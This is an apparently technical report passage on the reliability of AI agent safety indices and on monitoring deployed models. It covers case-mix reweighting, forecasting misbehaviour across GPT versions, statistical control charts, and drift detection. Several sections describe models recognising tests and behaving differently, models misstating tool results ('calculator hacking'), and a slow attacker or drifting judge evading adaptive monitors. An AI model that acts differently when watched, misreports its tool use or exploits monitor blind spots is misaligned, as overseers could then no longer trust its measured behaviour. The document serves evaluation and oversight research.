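| A system that recognises tests | The link between the measured $q_k$ and the real one | The agent is careful only with files that look fake | Make the test more realistic |

### Recalculating for a new case mix

With 30% hard episodes, the formula gives 0.70 × 1.69% + 0.30 × 66.4%, or 21.1%. This reweighting requires an estimate of the new shares, which might come from a pilot or an older system's logs, but no new tests. It works if the tests covered every kind of episode that occurs in deployment and the failure rate within each kind has not changed.

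The formula needs a measured failure rate for each kind of episode, and an untested kind has none. If voice messages were untested and made up 2% of the agent's work, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 4.8%, if none of those episodes fail, to 6.8%, if all of them do.

The failure rate within one kind of episode can also change because the kind is too broad. Suppose half the hard episodes in the test contained planted instructions and failed 90% of the time, and the other half were ambiguous requests that failed 42.8% of the time. If planted instructions grow to 80% of the hard episodes, the failure rate for hard episodes rises from 66.4% to 80.6%. The overall rate is then 5.6%, even though hard episodes still make up 5% of all episodes. Splitting the kind in two would solve this, but would leave fewer test episodes in each part.

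Reweighting magnifies the sampling error of small categories. A test of 1,000 episodes with the original mix contains 50 hard ones. The standard error of the any-failure rate estimated from this test is about 0.5 percentage points for the original mix and 2.0 points for the new one. If the tester instead ran 500 episodes of each kind, the standard errors would be 0.6 and 0.8 points. A tester who expects the mix to change should run a larger share of hard episodes than the current mix contains, then reweight the results.

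Changing the case mix can also change which of two models looks safer. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on harmful requests adapted to ten countries, with 450 prompts per country. The table gives the share of prompts on which each of two models behaved unsafely.

| Prompts | GPT-5.4 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40.4% | 29.1% |
| Türkiye | 33.8% | 32.0% |
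| United Arab Emirates | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Average of ten countries | 47.1% | 50.0% |

GPT-5.4 is slightly safer on average, but Gemini-3-Flash is safer on the American prompts. In a mix of American and Emirati prompts, GPT-5.4 would be safer only if more than 41% were Emirati. Half of the topics differ from country to country, so the Emirati prompts may have been harder. All the prompts also came from a search for requests that make a model fail, so reweighting these figures by each country's number of users would not predict failures in ordinary use.

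### The worst case over a stated range

A tester seldom knows the future mix of cases but may be able to state a range. If hard episodes will make up at most 15% of the work, the any-failure rate will be at most 11.4% and the index at least 0.40, because the rate rises steadily with the share of hard episodes. With more than two kinds of episode, the tester can find the highest possible rate by starting each kind at its minimum share, then giving what remains to the kind with the highest failure rate until it reaches its maximum, then to the next highest, until the shares total 100%.

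The same calculation can also give the largest acceptable share of hard episodes in the agent's work, which is 12.8% if the company can tolerate failures in 10% of episodes. A buyer may find this limit more useful than the index, since the buyer probably knows more than the tester about the department's post.

Testers who can't sort episodes into kinds can use a cruder bound. If no case becomes more than Γ times as common as in the test, the failure rate can't exceed Γ times the measured rate. With Γ = 3, the bound for the office agent is 14.8%. This is higher than 11.4% because it allows for the rare failures among ordinary episodes also becoming three times as common.

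Both bounds assume that behaviour on each case stays the same. If the failure rate within each kind of episode could also rise by half, the worst case with 15% hard episodes would be 17.1%. Judging whether "by half" is a reasonable allowance takes evidence from real deployments.

### When behaviour or the system changes

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, from the same project as Rabanser and colleagues' work on reliability. Agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. A tester would naturally count both wordings as the same kind of case, so reweighting would not account for the change. The Princeton researchers also found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025,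 while overall reliability improved only marginally. An old index may therefore no longer apply after an upgrade to a more capable model.

The best data on successive versions come from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models. These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

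| Misbehaviour | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |

The rates moved in different directions, sometimes by a factor of two or more. Changes in what users asked may explain some of this movement. The rates also varied over time within one model's deployment, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the variation from one model to the next. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the system being measured did not stay entirely the same within a deployment.

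To forecast how often a new model would misbehave, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with its predecessor, removed the last answer, and had the new model write another. A grading model then counted the misbehaviour. The method correctly predicted one large increase. GPT-5.2 had misstated or invented the results of its tools 65 times per 100,000 answers. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, and the actual rate was 207.

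Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue, though they were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

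Williams and colleagues also worked out how much of the error came from the mix of conversations. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own conversations again, as well as GPT-5.2's, and compared the two sets of results with each other and with its real behaviour. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real one, probably because the test used different software to generate answers. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

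Case mix may not be the smaller problem in other settings. The conversations came from successive versions of one chat product, so users' requests had probably changed fairly little. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

An any-failure index would have hidden even the worst forecasting error, which was for calculator hacking. The report's bounds for separate failure rates apply to 19 of the 20 categories; the other only records whether the model mentions being tested. Using the forecast rates, the share of answers with any misbehaviour is between 0.34% and 1.22%, which gives an index of 0.75 to 0.90. Using the real rates, the share is between 0.32% and 1.44%, which gives an index of 0.73 to 0.91. The index would have looked accurate because calculator hacking is rare compared with, for example, presenting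 invented facts as true, and because some of the other forecasts were too high.

Agents are harder to test realistically because their tools change things in the outside world. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulation for testing customer-service agents before release. The simulation uses imitations of the tools that can alter data, so it does not test side effects, delays or the behaviour of the underlying systems. Those side effects may determine whether the office agent does any harm when it exceeds a permission. The simulation did detect a server set up without the component that reads the agent's tool calls, and this fault could make an agent fail even if the model had not changed.

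Simulations can be made more realistic. Williams and colleagues simulated the tools used in OpenAI employees' coding sessions, then asked a model to pick the real session from each pair. The model chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time at first. Once the simulator had the original code, records of earlier tool calls and similar information, the model chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. Even convincing sessions could still misrepresent how often failures occur.

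### The same misbehaviour in tests and in use

OpenAI's standard safety tests include prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report GPT-5.4's failure rates on these tests alongside its failure rates in real use.

| Misbehaviour | Failures in the test | Failures per 100,000 answers in use | Test rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
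| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hateful content | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The test rates are mostly far higher because most real conversations, unlike the test cases, give the model no occasion to fail. The tests were never meant to estimate how often failures occur in use. But the ratio between the two rates varies too much for a single conversion factor to work. The last row is the most worrying because reweighting a rate of zero still gives zero. Unless the test's rate was rounded down, the real failures came from prompts unlike those in the test or from the model behaving differently on similar prompts.

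The tests were also poor at predicting whether a new model would be better or worse than the last. Among 13 cases in which a real rate changed by at least half, the tests predicted the direction correctly in 7, about as often as chance. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures in the test for violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulated conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases.

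OpenAI researchers evaluated OpenAI's own method, using a grading model that can make mistakes. They adjusted the method after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the real rates used to judge the forecasts. The ChatGPT data exclude business accounts, use through other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so they give little indication of the gap for something like the office agent.

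### Users who seek out failures

A model's average failure rate across ordinary users can be almost irrelevant to how often it fails under attack. GPT-5.4 behaved unsafely 47.1% of the time on the prompts of Choi and colleagues. In ChatGPT, the 11 categories of disallowed content together accounted for at most 0.31% of the same model's answers. The two studies cover different content, count failures differently, and may have run the model with different settings, so the roughly 150-fold difference is only a rough guide. A higher rate on the benchmark is expected, since all of its prompts were designed to elicit unsafe behavior.

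An attacker changes the shares in the formula for q in response to the failure rates. Suppose the office agent leaks private data in 20% of hard episodes, which come in ten equally common varieties. One variety leads to a leak 90% of the time, and each of the other nine about 12% of the time. The 20% average is right for someone who meets the varieties at random, but an attacker who finds the worst one can use it every time and cause a leak in 90% of episodes.

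Reweighting the index by last month's logs doesn't account for attackers, who will switch to another kind of attack when the developer fixes the first. For them, the relevant figure is the highest failure rate over all the cases they could construct. Testing can show that this rate is at least as high as the worst one found, but it can't easily rule out a higher one. A tester could report the any-failure rate for ordinary users and the highest known rate for attackers separately, since averaging the two would require guessing how many users are attackers.

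### Systems that recognise a test

So far, the failure rates measured in a test have at least described how the system behaves on the cases tested. They may not if the system can tell that it is being tested and acts differently. Suppose it fails at rate $q_R$ when it recognises a test and at rate $q_U$ when it doesn't. If it believes it is in a test in a share $p_T$ of test episodes and a share $p_D$ of real ones, the gap between its real and measured failure rates is

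$$q_{\text{real}} - q_{\text{test}} = (p_T - p_D)(q_U - q_R)$$

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in several kinds of tests with its behaviour in real conversations:

| Sign of recognition | Tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls the episode a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| The model's own reasoning mentions that this is a test of its alignment | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
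| The model reasons about how it is being supervised | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |

The first row covers tests of both safety and capability, while the other two cover only tests of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended. The copies seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. In the simulated conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

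Suppose these figures applied to the office agent, and it recognised every test episode and mistook 5.38% of real episodes for tests. If it failed 4.9% of the time when it thought it was being tested and 10% of the time otherwise, its real failure rate would be 9.7% and its index would be 0.43, not 0.55. Running more test episodes would only make the 4.9% estimate more precise.

However, a copy's ability to identify a test when asked does not prove that the original model noticed without being asked, or behaved differently as a result. How often the model's own reasoning mentions being tested is more direct evidence, but it could miss recognition that the model doesn't write down. Williams and colleagues found that such reasoning was more often judged to affect decisions in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. They do not report how much the failure rate changed, so $q_U - q_R$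 remains unknown. The difference could be negative if a model treats an obviously contrived scenario as a game and misbehaves more than it would in real use.

### Latent trait scores in a new setting

A latent trait score can predict failures less accurately when deployment conditions change. The statistical model behind the score separates a system's safety from the difficulty of the test items, but those difficulties can change too. If a request becomes harder to handle safely in deployment, a system with the same latent score will fail it more often.

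Zhang and colleagues measured this across the ten languages of the MultiJail prompts. Their formula for the probability of a safe response extends the two-parameter model with a term for each thing that might change:

$$P = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

Here θ is the general safety of model j, and δ is how much safer or less safe that model is in language L than in English. The difficulty of prompt i in English is β, the general effect of the language is γ, and τ is the extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The discrimination, α, is the same in every language.

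Excluding the 40 prompts used to fix the scale, 44% of prompts in Javanese had an extra difficulty larger than the general effect of the language, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. This extra difficulty, τ, could be positive or negative, and its typical size was 0.46. At the average discrimination of 2.72, a model whose safety is one unit above a prompt's difficulty passes 94% of the time. If the prompt becomes 0.46 harder, the model passes 81% of the time, so its failure rate triples.

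Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few of the largest values came from bad translations, including one that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Prompts about physical crimes such as theft changed more than prompts about discrimination.

A single correction for each language would not work either, because the same language affects models differently. GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. On another benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English.

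If every model does worse in Swahili, analysts can't tell from the results alone whether the prompts became harder or the models less safe. They therefore choose anchors, which are items they assume are equally difficult in both settings. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts whose behaviour changed least between languages, and checked the method on simulated data in which half the prompts changed difficulty. When as many prompts became easier as harder, only 4% of the chosen anchors had changed difficulty. When all the changed prompts became harder, 60% of the anchors had changed, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. The method is least reliable when new conditions make many cases harder at once, which is the change a safety tester would most want to detect.

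Latent scores still have some predictive value in a new setting. When Zhang and colleagues hid all the results in one language and predicted them from the others, the AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.939 when they hid a random fifth of the data. For a developer whose models were all missing from the data, the AUC was 0.834, which was worse than the 0.863 they got by looking up how often other models passed the same prompt in the same language. Predictions with a good AUC could still give the wrong failure rate, and so the wrong index.

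### Industry's allowance for drift

Manufacturers who follow Six Sigma, a quality programme that began at Motorola in 1986, assume that a process will drift by 1.5 standard deviations over the long term. A process with six standard deviations between its mean and the nearest limit would then have only 4.5, so its capability index would drop from 2.0 to 1.5. The programme's target of 3.4 defects per million allows for this drift.

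The figure of 1.5 is poorly supported. Mikel Harry, one of the programme's founders, based it on the tolerances in a stack of discs and claimed that all processes shift by this much every 50 samples. The statistician Donald Wheeler called the shift "goofy". According to a reader's comment in Quality Digest, Harry first used the figure as a design margin, telling engineers to simulate a product with every critical part shifted 1.5 standard deviations in the worst direction. The commenter considers that use sensible, but thinks it absurd to assume that a real process could stay shifted that far over a million parts without anyone noticing.

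Harry later defended the correction on different grounds, writing on iSixSigma, a website for quality professionals, that random sampling error alone could account for the shift. But sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, so one fixed allowance can't suit every process. An allowance for sampling error also doesn't account for new users, tools or attackers. In another answer on the site, he restricted the correction to single characteristics of a product, which would rule out applying it to an index that combines several requirements.

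Applying the allowance to the office agent anyway would lower its index from 0.55 to 0.05 and raise its any-failure rate to 44%, as would happen if hard episodes made up 65% of the work. Increasing the share of hard episodes to 30% is equivalent to a shift of only 0.85 standard deviations, while increasing it to 100% is equivalent to a shift of 2.1.

Nobody appears to have measured a typical shift for AI systems. That would require comparing many systems' indices before release with their failure rates afterwards, using the same definition of failure. The ChatGPT forecasts are a start. Even the miss on calculator hacking lowers the index only from 1.38 to 1.13, or about 0.76 standard deviations, well within the industrial allowance. But those forecasts came from replaying real conversations with one company's chat models. For ordinary tests, the gap can be larger and in the opposite direction.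 GPT-5.4's failure rate for graphic violence was lower in use than in the test, an improvement of 2.7 standard deviations.

Until such measurements exist for the kind of system being evaluated, stating the range of conditions under which the index holds is easier to justify than subtracting a fixed amount from it. For the office agent, the claim would be that the index is at least 0.40 as long as hard episodes make up no more than 15% of its work and the agent behaves on them as it did in the test.

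## How can one tell that an index no longer holds?

The claim that the office agent's index is at least 0.40 depends on the agent's mix of work and its behaviour, and either can change unnoticed after release. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats monitoring for such changes as statistical process control. A monitor needs a reference period of normal behaviour, a quantity to track, a rule for raising an alarm, and a limit on how often false alarms may occur.

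### A control chart for the office agent

Shewhart's control chart is the simplest such monitor. Suppose the company randomly samples 500 of the agent's episodes each week and labels each one for any failure. At the tested rate of 4.93%, a batch contains 24.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.0493 × 0.9507), or 4.8. The customary limits are three standard deviations from the mean, at 10.1 and 39.2, so 40 failures would raise an alarm.

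| True any-failure rate | Average failures per batch | Chance of 40 or more | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.93% (no change) | 24.6 | 0.2% | about 480 batches |
| 6% | 30 | 4% | about 24 batches |
| 8% | 40 | 52% | about 2 batches |
| 21.1% | 106 | almost 100% | 1 batch |

The chart would detect the move to the department with outside mail in the first week, but it would take nearly half a year to detect a rise to 6%. That delay may be tolerable, because the index would drop only from 0.55 to 0.52. However, it also means that a chart showing no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

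The false-alarm rate also depends on how precisely the reference rate was measured. If the 4.93% came from a test of 1,000 episodes, the true rate could easily have been 5.6%, and the chart would then raise a false alarm about once in 60 batches. Ordinary weeks also differ. If the share of hard episodes normally varies with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the failure count has a standard deviation of 5.8, and the upper limit should be about 42. It is therefore safer to calculate the limits from the spread among several ordinary batches than from the binomial formula.

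### Several failure rates at once

An any-failure chart can miss a serious change. The update described earlier, which made the office agent leak more data but misreport less, lowered the any-failure rate to 4.46%, so this chart would almost never signal. Hotelling's T² chart, which TIBCO's *Common Types of Multivariate Control Charts* describes as the multivariate equivalent of an ordinary chart for averages, tracks all the failure counts together:

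$$T^2 = (x-\mu)'\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

Here x is the list of counts in the new batch, and μ and Σ are the means and covariance matrix from the reference period. With three counts, a limit of 14.2 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.27% if the counts are roughly normal, which is a crude approximation with only about six leaks per batch. The table shows three invented batches.

| | Leaks | Permission breaches | Inaccurate reports | T² |
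|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reference average* | *6.0* | *9.9* | *14.8* | |
| *Upper limit* | *13.2* | *19.2* | *26.1* | *14.2* |
| Batch A | 12 | 18 | 25 | 14.4 |
| Batch B | 12 | 10 | 5 | 16.1 |
| Batch C | 12 | 10 | 25 | 12.1 |

No single count crosses its own limit in any batch. Batch A signals because all three counts are high together. Batch B has half as many failures as A but signals more strongly, because leaks and inaccurate reports normally rise and fall together but here moved in opposite directions. In batch C, leaks and inaccurate reports are both high, which is less surprising.

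T² measures how unusual a batch is, not whether it is worse. Even a batch with no failures would score 22.6, so someone has to trace every alarm back to the separate evaluations. *Decomposition of T² for Multivariate Control Chart Interpretation* (Mason, Tracy and Young, 1995) recommends splitting T² into independent parts. For batch B, leaks contribute 6.2, permission breaches (given the number of leaks) 0.2, and inaccurate reports (given both) 9.7. Only the last part exceeds 9, the three-standard-deviation limit for one part, so there were unusually few inaccurate reports for a week with so many leaks. But if the calculation starts with inaccurate reports, they contribute 6.6 and leaks contribute 9.4. The split shows that the combination of leaks and inaccurate reports is unusual, but not which of the two changed. The agent may be leaking more, or the judge may have stopped detecting false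 reports.

A T² chart would take very roughly 20 batches to detect the update, no faster than a separate chart for leaks, but it covers every combination of changes with one false-alarm rate. Because a T² chart mainly tracks averages, JMP's *Multivariate Control Chart* adds a chart of residuals that also responds to changes in correlation. The added chart would help little for the office agent, since the correlation between leaks and permission breaches is the same whether 5% or 30% of episodes are hard.

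Pooling different kinds of episode can also hide a change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality confined to one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the drop, even when a strong judge checked 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it, using a stricter alarm threshold to account for the number of monitors.

### Slow changes and moving baselines

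A control chart considers each batch by itself, so it wastes the evidence in a long run of slightly bad weeks. Change-point rules accumulate that evidence. The best known, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up how far each batch exceeds a reference value and never lets the total fall below zero. With $x_t$ failures in batch t and a reference value of 27, roughly midway between the averages for 4.93% and 6%, the total is

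$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 27)$$

By a standard approximation, an alarm set at a total of 23 would detect a rise to 6% after about 8 batches instead of 24, with about as many false alarms as the ordinary chart. It would still detect a rise to 21.1% in the first batch.

All these rules compare new batches with a fixed reference period. An AI system that learns as it works may change for legitimate reasons, and then a fixed reference produces constant alarms. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions, ten of which had changing answers. A chart with fixed limits signalled repeatedly as the agents learned, while one that recalculated its limits from the latest 200 steps rarely signalled.

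Because the limits move, a slow attacker can also evade the chart. Helm and colleagues made one agent give useless answers increasingly often, up to 75% of the time. When it reached that level within 10 steps, the adaptive chart signalled clearly. When it took 800 steps, the limits drifted along with the behaviour and the chart mostly missed it, although the other agents' accuracy ended up lower than after the sudden attack. Helm and colleagues prove that a sufficiently slow attacker can evade any adaptive chart of this kind, but can only do a limited amount of damage that way. They conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off.

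The fixed reference is better for a capability index because the index is a claim about a particular level of performance. Suppose the office agent's failure rate rose by 0.05 percentage points per batch. A chart that compared each batch with the previous 20 would show a difference of only about half a percentage point each time, so it would seldom signal as the rate rose from 4.93% to 21.1%. The fixed chart would probably signal before the rate reached 7%. If the company accepts some change as legitimate learning, it can test the agent again and then set a new reference.

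### Checking after every episode

Many teams check their dashboards constantly, but ordinary significance tests do not account for repeated checks. Li tested what he describes as the usual industry practice, which is to run a 5% significance test on a rolling window after every new observation. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Tests built on betting stay valid however often anyone checks the results. They resemble the sequential tests used before release, but can run indefinitely. Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and bets that the office agent's failure rate has risen from 4.93% to 6%. Each failure multiplies the money by 0.06/0.0493, or 1.22, and each success multiplies it by 0.94/0.9507, or 0.989. If the rate is still 4.93%, the bettor gains nothing on average, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most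 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the rate has not changed.

If the rate were 21.1% from the start, the money would reach 20 units after about 90 episodes on average. At 6%, it would take about 2,600 episodes. A later change takes longer to detect because the bettor loses money before the rate changes. After 10,000 episodes without a change, one unit would typically have shrunk to about 1/50,000 of a unit.

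Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use a version that avoids this by starting a new game at every observation and adding up the money in all of them:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the return on the latest bet and $\lambda_t$ is its size. If the bets are fair, raising the alarm at M = 10,000 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 observations before a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues also learn from past data what to bet on, so nobody has to guess in advance what will change. Their bets are only approximately fair because the method estimates normal behaviour from a calibration set, but 30 records were enough to control false alarms in their experiments.

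One test of the method used clinical notes that an AI system drafted for rheumatologists, before and after a known model update. The method's monitors detected the update much faster than monitors that tracked a fixed direction of change. One version, which describes changes in words, found that after the update doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or cut irrelevant material. The update was an improvement, and many of the rheumatologists agreed. Such an alarm shows that the notes have changed, and perhaps how, but doesn't give a failure rate. Thirty records are too few to establish one, since at a failure rate of 4.93% they would contain only one or two failures.

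### When the judge drifts or failures go unseen

Monitoring failure rates requires trustworthy labels for deployment episodes, but nobody knows the right answers in advance and people can label only a small sample. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many labels from a language model. In a test where the questions became too hard for the monitored model, this raised the alarm considerably sooner, and false alarms stayed below the 15% target throughout. The extra labels helped more when the labelling model was more accurate.

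The chart can look normal when the judge misses failures. Suppose the office agent's failure rate rises to 6% just as a new version of the judge begins to miss one failure in five. The chart would show 4.8%, slightly better than before. If the judge became stricter and wrongly failed 2% of good episodes, the recorded rate would rise to 6.8% and set off an alarm in about six batches, even though nothing was wrong with the agent.

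*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the quality of the signal matters for a monitor that stops a conversation when a safety score falls below a threshold. The monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset using a classifier trained for the task, but less than 80% in another using a general-purpose safety classifier. Its guarantee relies on a threshold set with labelled examples from the same distribution as deployment, so a distribution shift can also invalidate the guarantee.

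Li keeps a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors, to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. The current judge rescores an anchor at regular intervals, and a second betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. Because the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can move that gap. If the anchor test signals before the main monitor or soon after it, the method attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the system.

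Li tried this on two real changes to a judge. The method identified a switch to a different version of Google's Gemini in all 60 runs. It correctly attributed the effect of a stricter scoring prompt to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and 240 of 240 on another. But if the agent and the judge change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the judge, so someone should label recent episodes by hand before dismissing the alarm. Anchors labelled before a new kind of failure appeared also can't show whether the judge detects that failure.

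### Has the model itself changed?

Developers and hosting companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. An outside tester can look for this by sending it a fixed set of questions from time to time, which needs no labels from deployment. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested three such checks using their latent trait model:

| Check | What it compares | What it detected |
|---|---|---|
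| Response pattern | The items a model passes and fails, against those expected at its latent score | 90% to 97% of models that were extra cautious on some items, 35% of those cautious on all |
| Ability shift | The latent score on 40 items, against an earlier score | 84% of models that were extra cautious on all items |
| Fingerprint | Individual answers, against stored ones | The right model in 13 of 14 cases |

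The extra caution came from an instruction that told the model it was being evaluated. A model that becomes cautious on only some items produces an odd pattern, such as refusing where similar models rarely do but complying where they usually refuse. A model that becomes more cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model with a higher score, so detecting the change requires comparing its score with an earlier one. Together, the first two checks detected 94% to 97% of the altered runs.

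The response-pattern check was set to flag 10% of unaltered models. That rate applies across models, not across repeated audits of one model, so an honest model with unusual habits might be flagged every time. The checks were also not tested on a model trained to evade them.

A fingerprint check has to allow for ordinary variation, because models don't always repeat their answers. A typical unchanged model's scored results differed between runs on 2.8% of items with one scoring method and 25% with another. The behaviour of one hosted model clearly changed over two months, although its name stayed the same. Its results differed on 33.6% of items, when resampling suggested that about 2% was normal.

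None of these checks states how small a change it can detect in a particular kind of misbehaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, built a test that does. It uses 30 questions in six wordings each for two dispositions, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and 35 single questions for harmful requests. Each version of a model answers everything twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance, and in Kaplan's experiments they did. The smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which for one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, came to:

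| Setting | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 3.2 points | 5.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Reasoning off | 8.0 points | 8.7 points | 21.7 points |

These are large changes for an index. An extra 3.2 points of failures would lower the office agent's index from 0.55 to 0.47, and an extra 14.7 points would lower it to 0.29. For a system with an index of 1, an extra 3.2 points would lower it to 0.61. More questions would make the test more sensitive, but a better judge would barely help, because most of the noise came from the models. A constant bias in the judge also cancels out when the same judge scores both versions, unless the change consists entirely of failures the judge misses.

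Kaplan then trained copies of the model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, a copy trained on three-quarters harmful advice had a self-interest score within 3 points of a copy trained only on good advice. With reasoning off, its score was 30 points worse. An index measured with reasoning on would therefore not have shown a large change that appears when an operator turns reasoning off to save money. In a preliminary run, a score that combined seven dispositions also did not change detectably, although self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan tested only two small models and did not test deliberate concealment.

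### What to do after an alarm

Xie points out that a change may require the developer to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them under the new conditions. For an index, that means withdrawing the published figure until someone has found the cause. Depending on the possible harm, the company might meanwhile switch off a feature or have people review the agent's actions. The investigation can proceed in this order:

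1. Check the judge against human labels. If the judge has changed, score the old and new episodes again with the same judge.
2. Break the failures down by requirement and by kind of episode. If only the shares of the different kinds have changed, reweighting the old results may be enough.
3. Run the original test again on the current system. A different result, beyond sampling error, means that the system has changed and needs a full new evaluation. The same result suggests that the cause lies in the new cases or in how the agent behaves outside the test.
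4. Calculate a new index from fresh episodes, and use a new stretch of stable operation as the reference period for the monitor.

The batch that triggered the alarm should not be used to calculate the new index, because its failure rate is likely to overstate the true rate. If the true rate is 6% and the control chart signals only when at least 8% of a batch fails, that batch alone would give an index of 0.47 or less instead of 0.52. About 2,300 new episodes would be enough to measure a 6% rate with a standard error of half a percentage point.

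A new reference period shows only that the system is stable again. If the office agent settled at a failure rate of 21.1%, a chart centred on 106 failures per batch would raise no alarm, but a company that tolerates failures in 10% of episodes still could not accept the agent. The control limits should be reset to match the agent's new behaviour without changing the company's specification limits.
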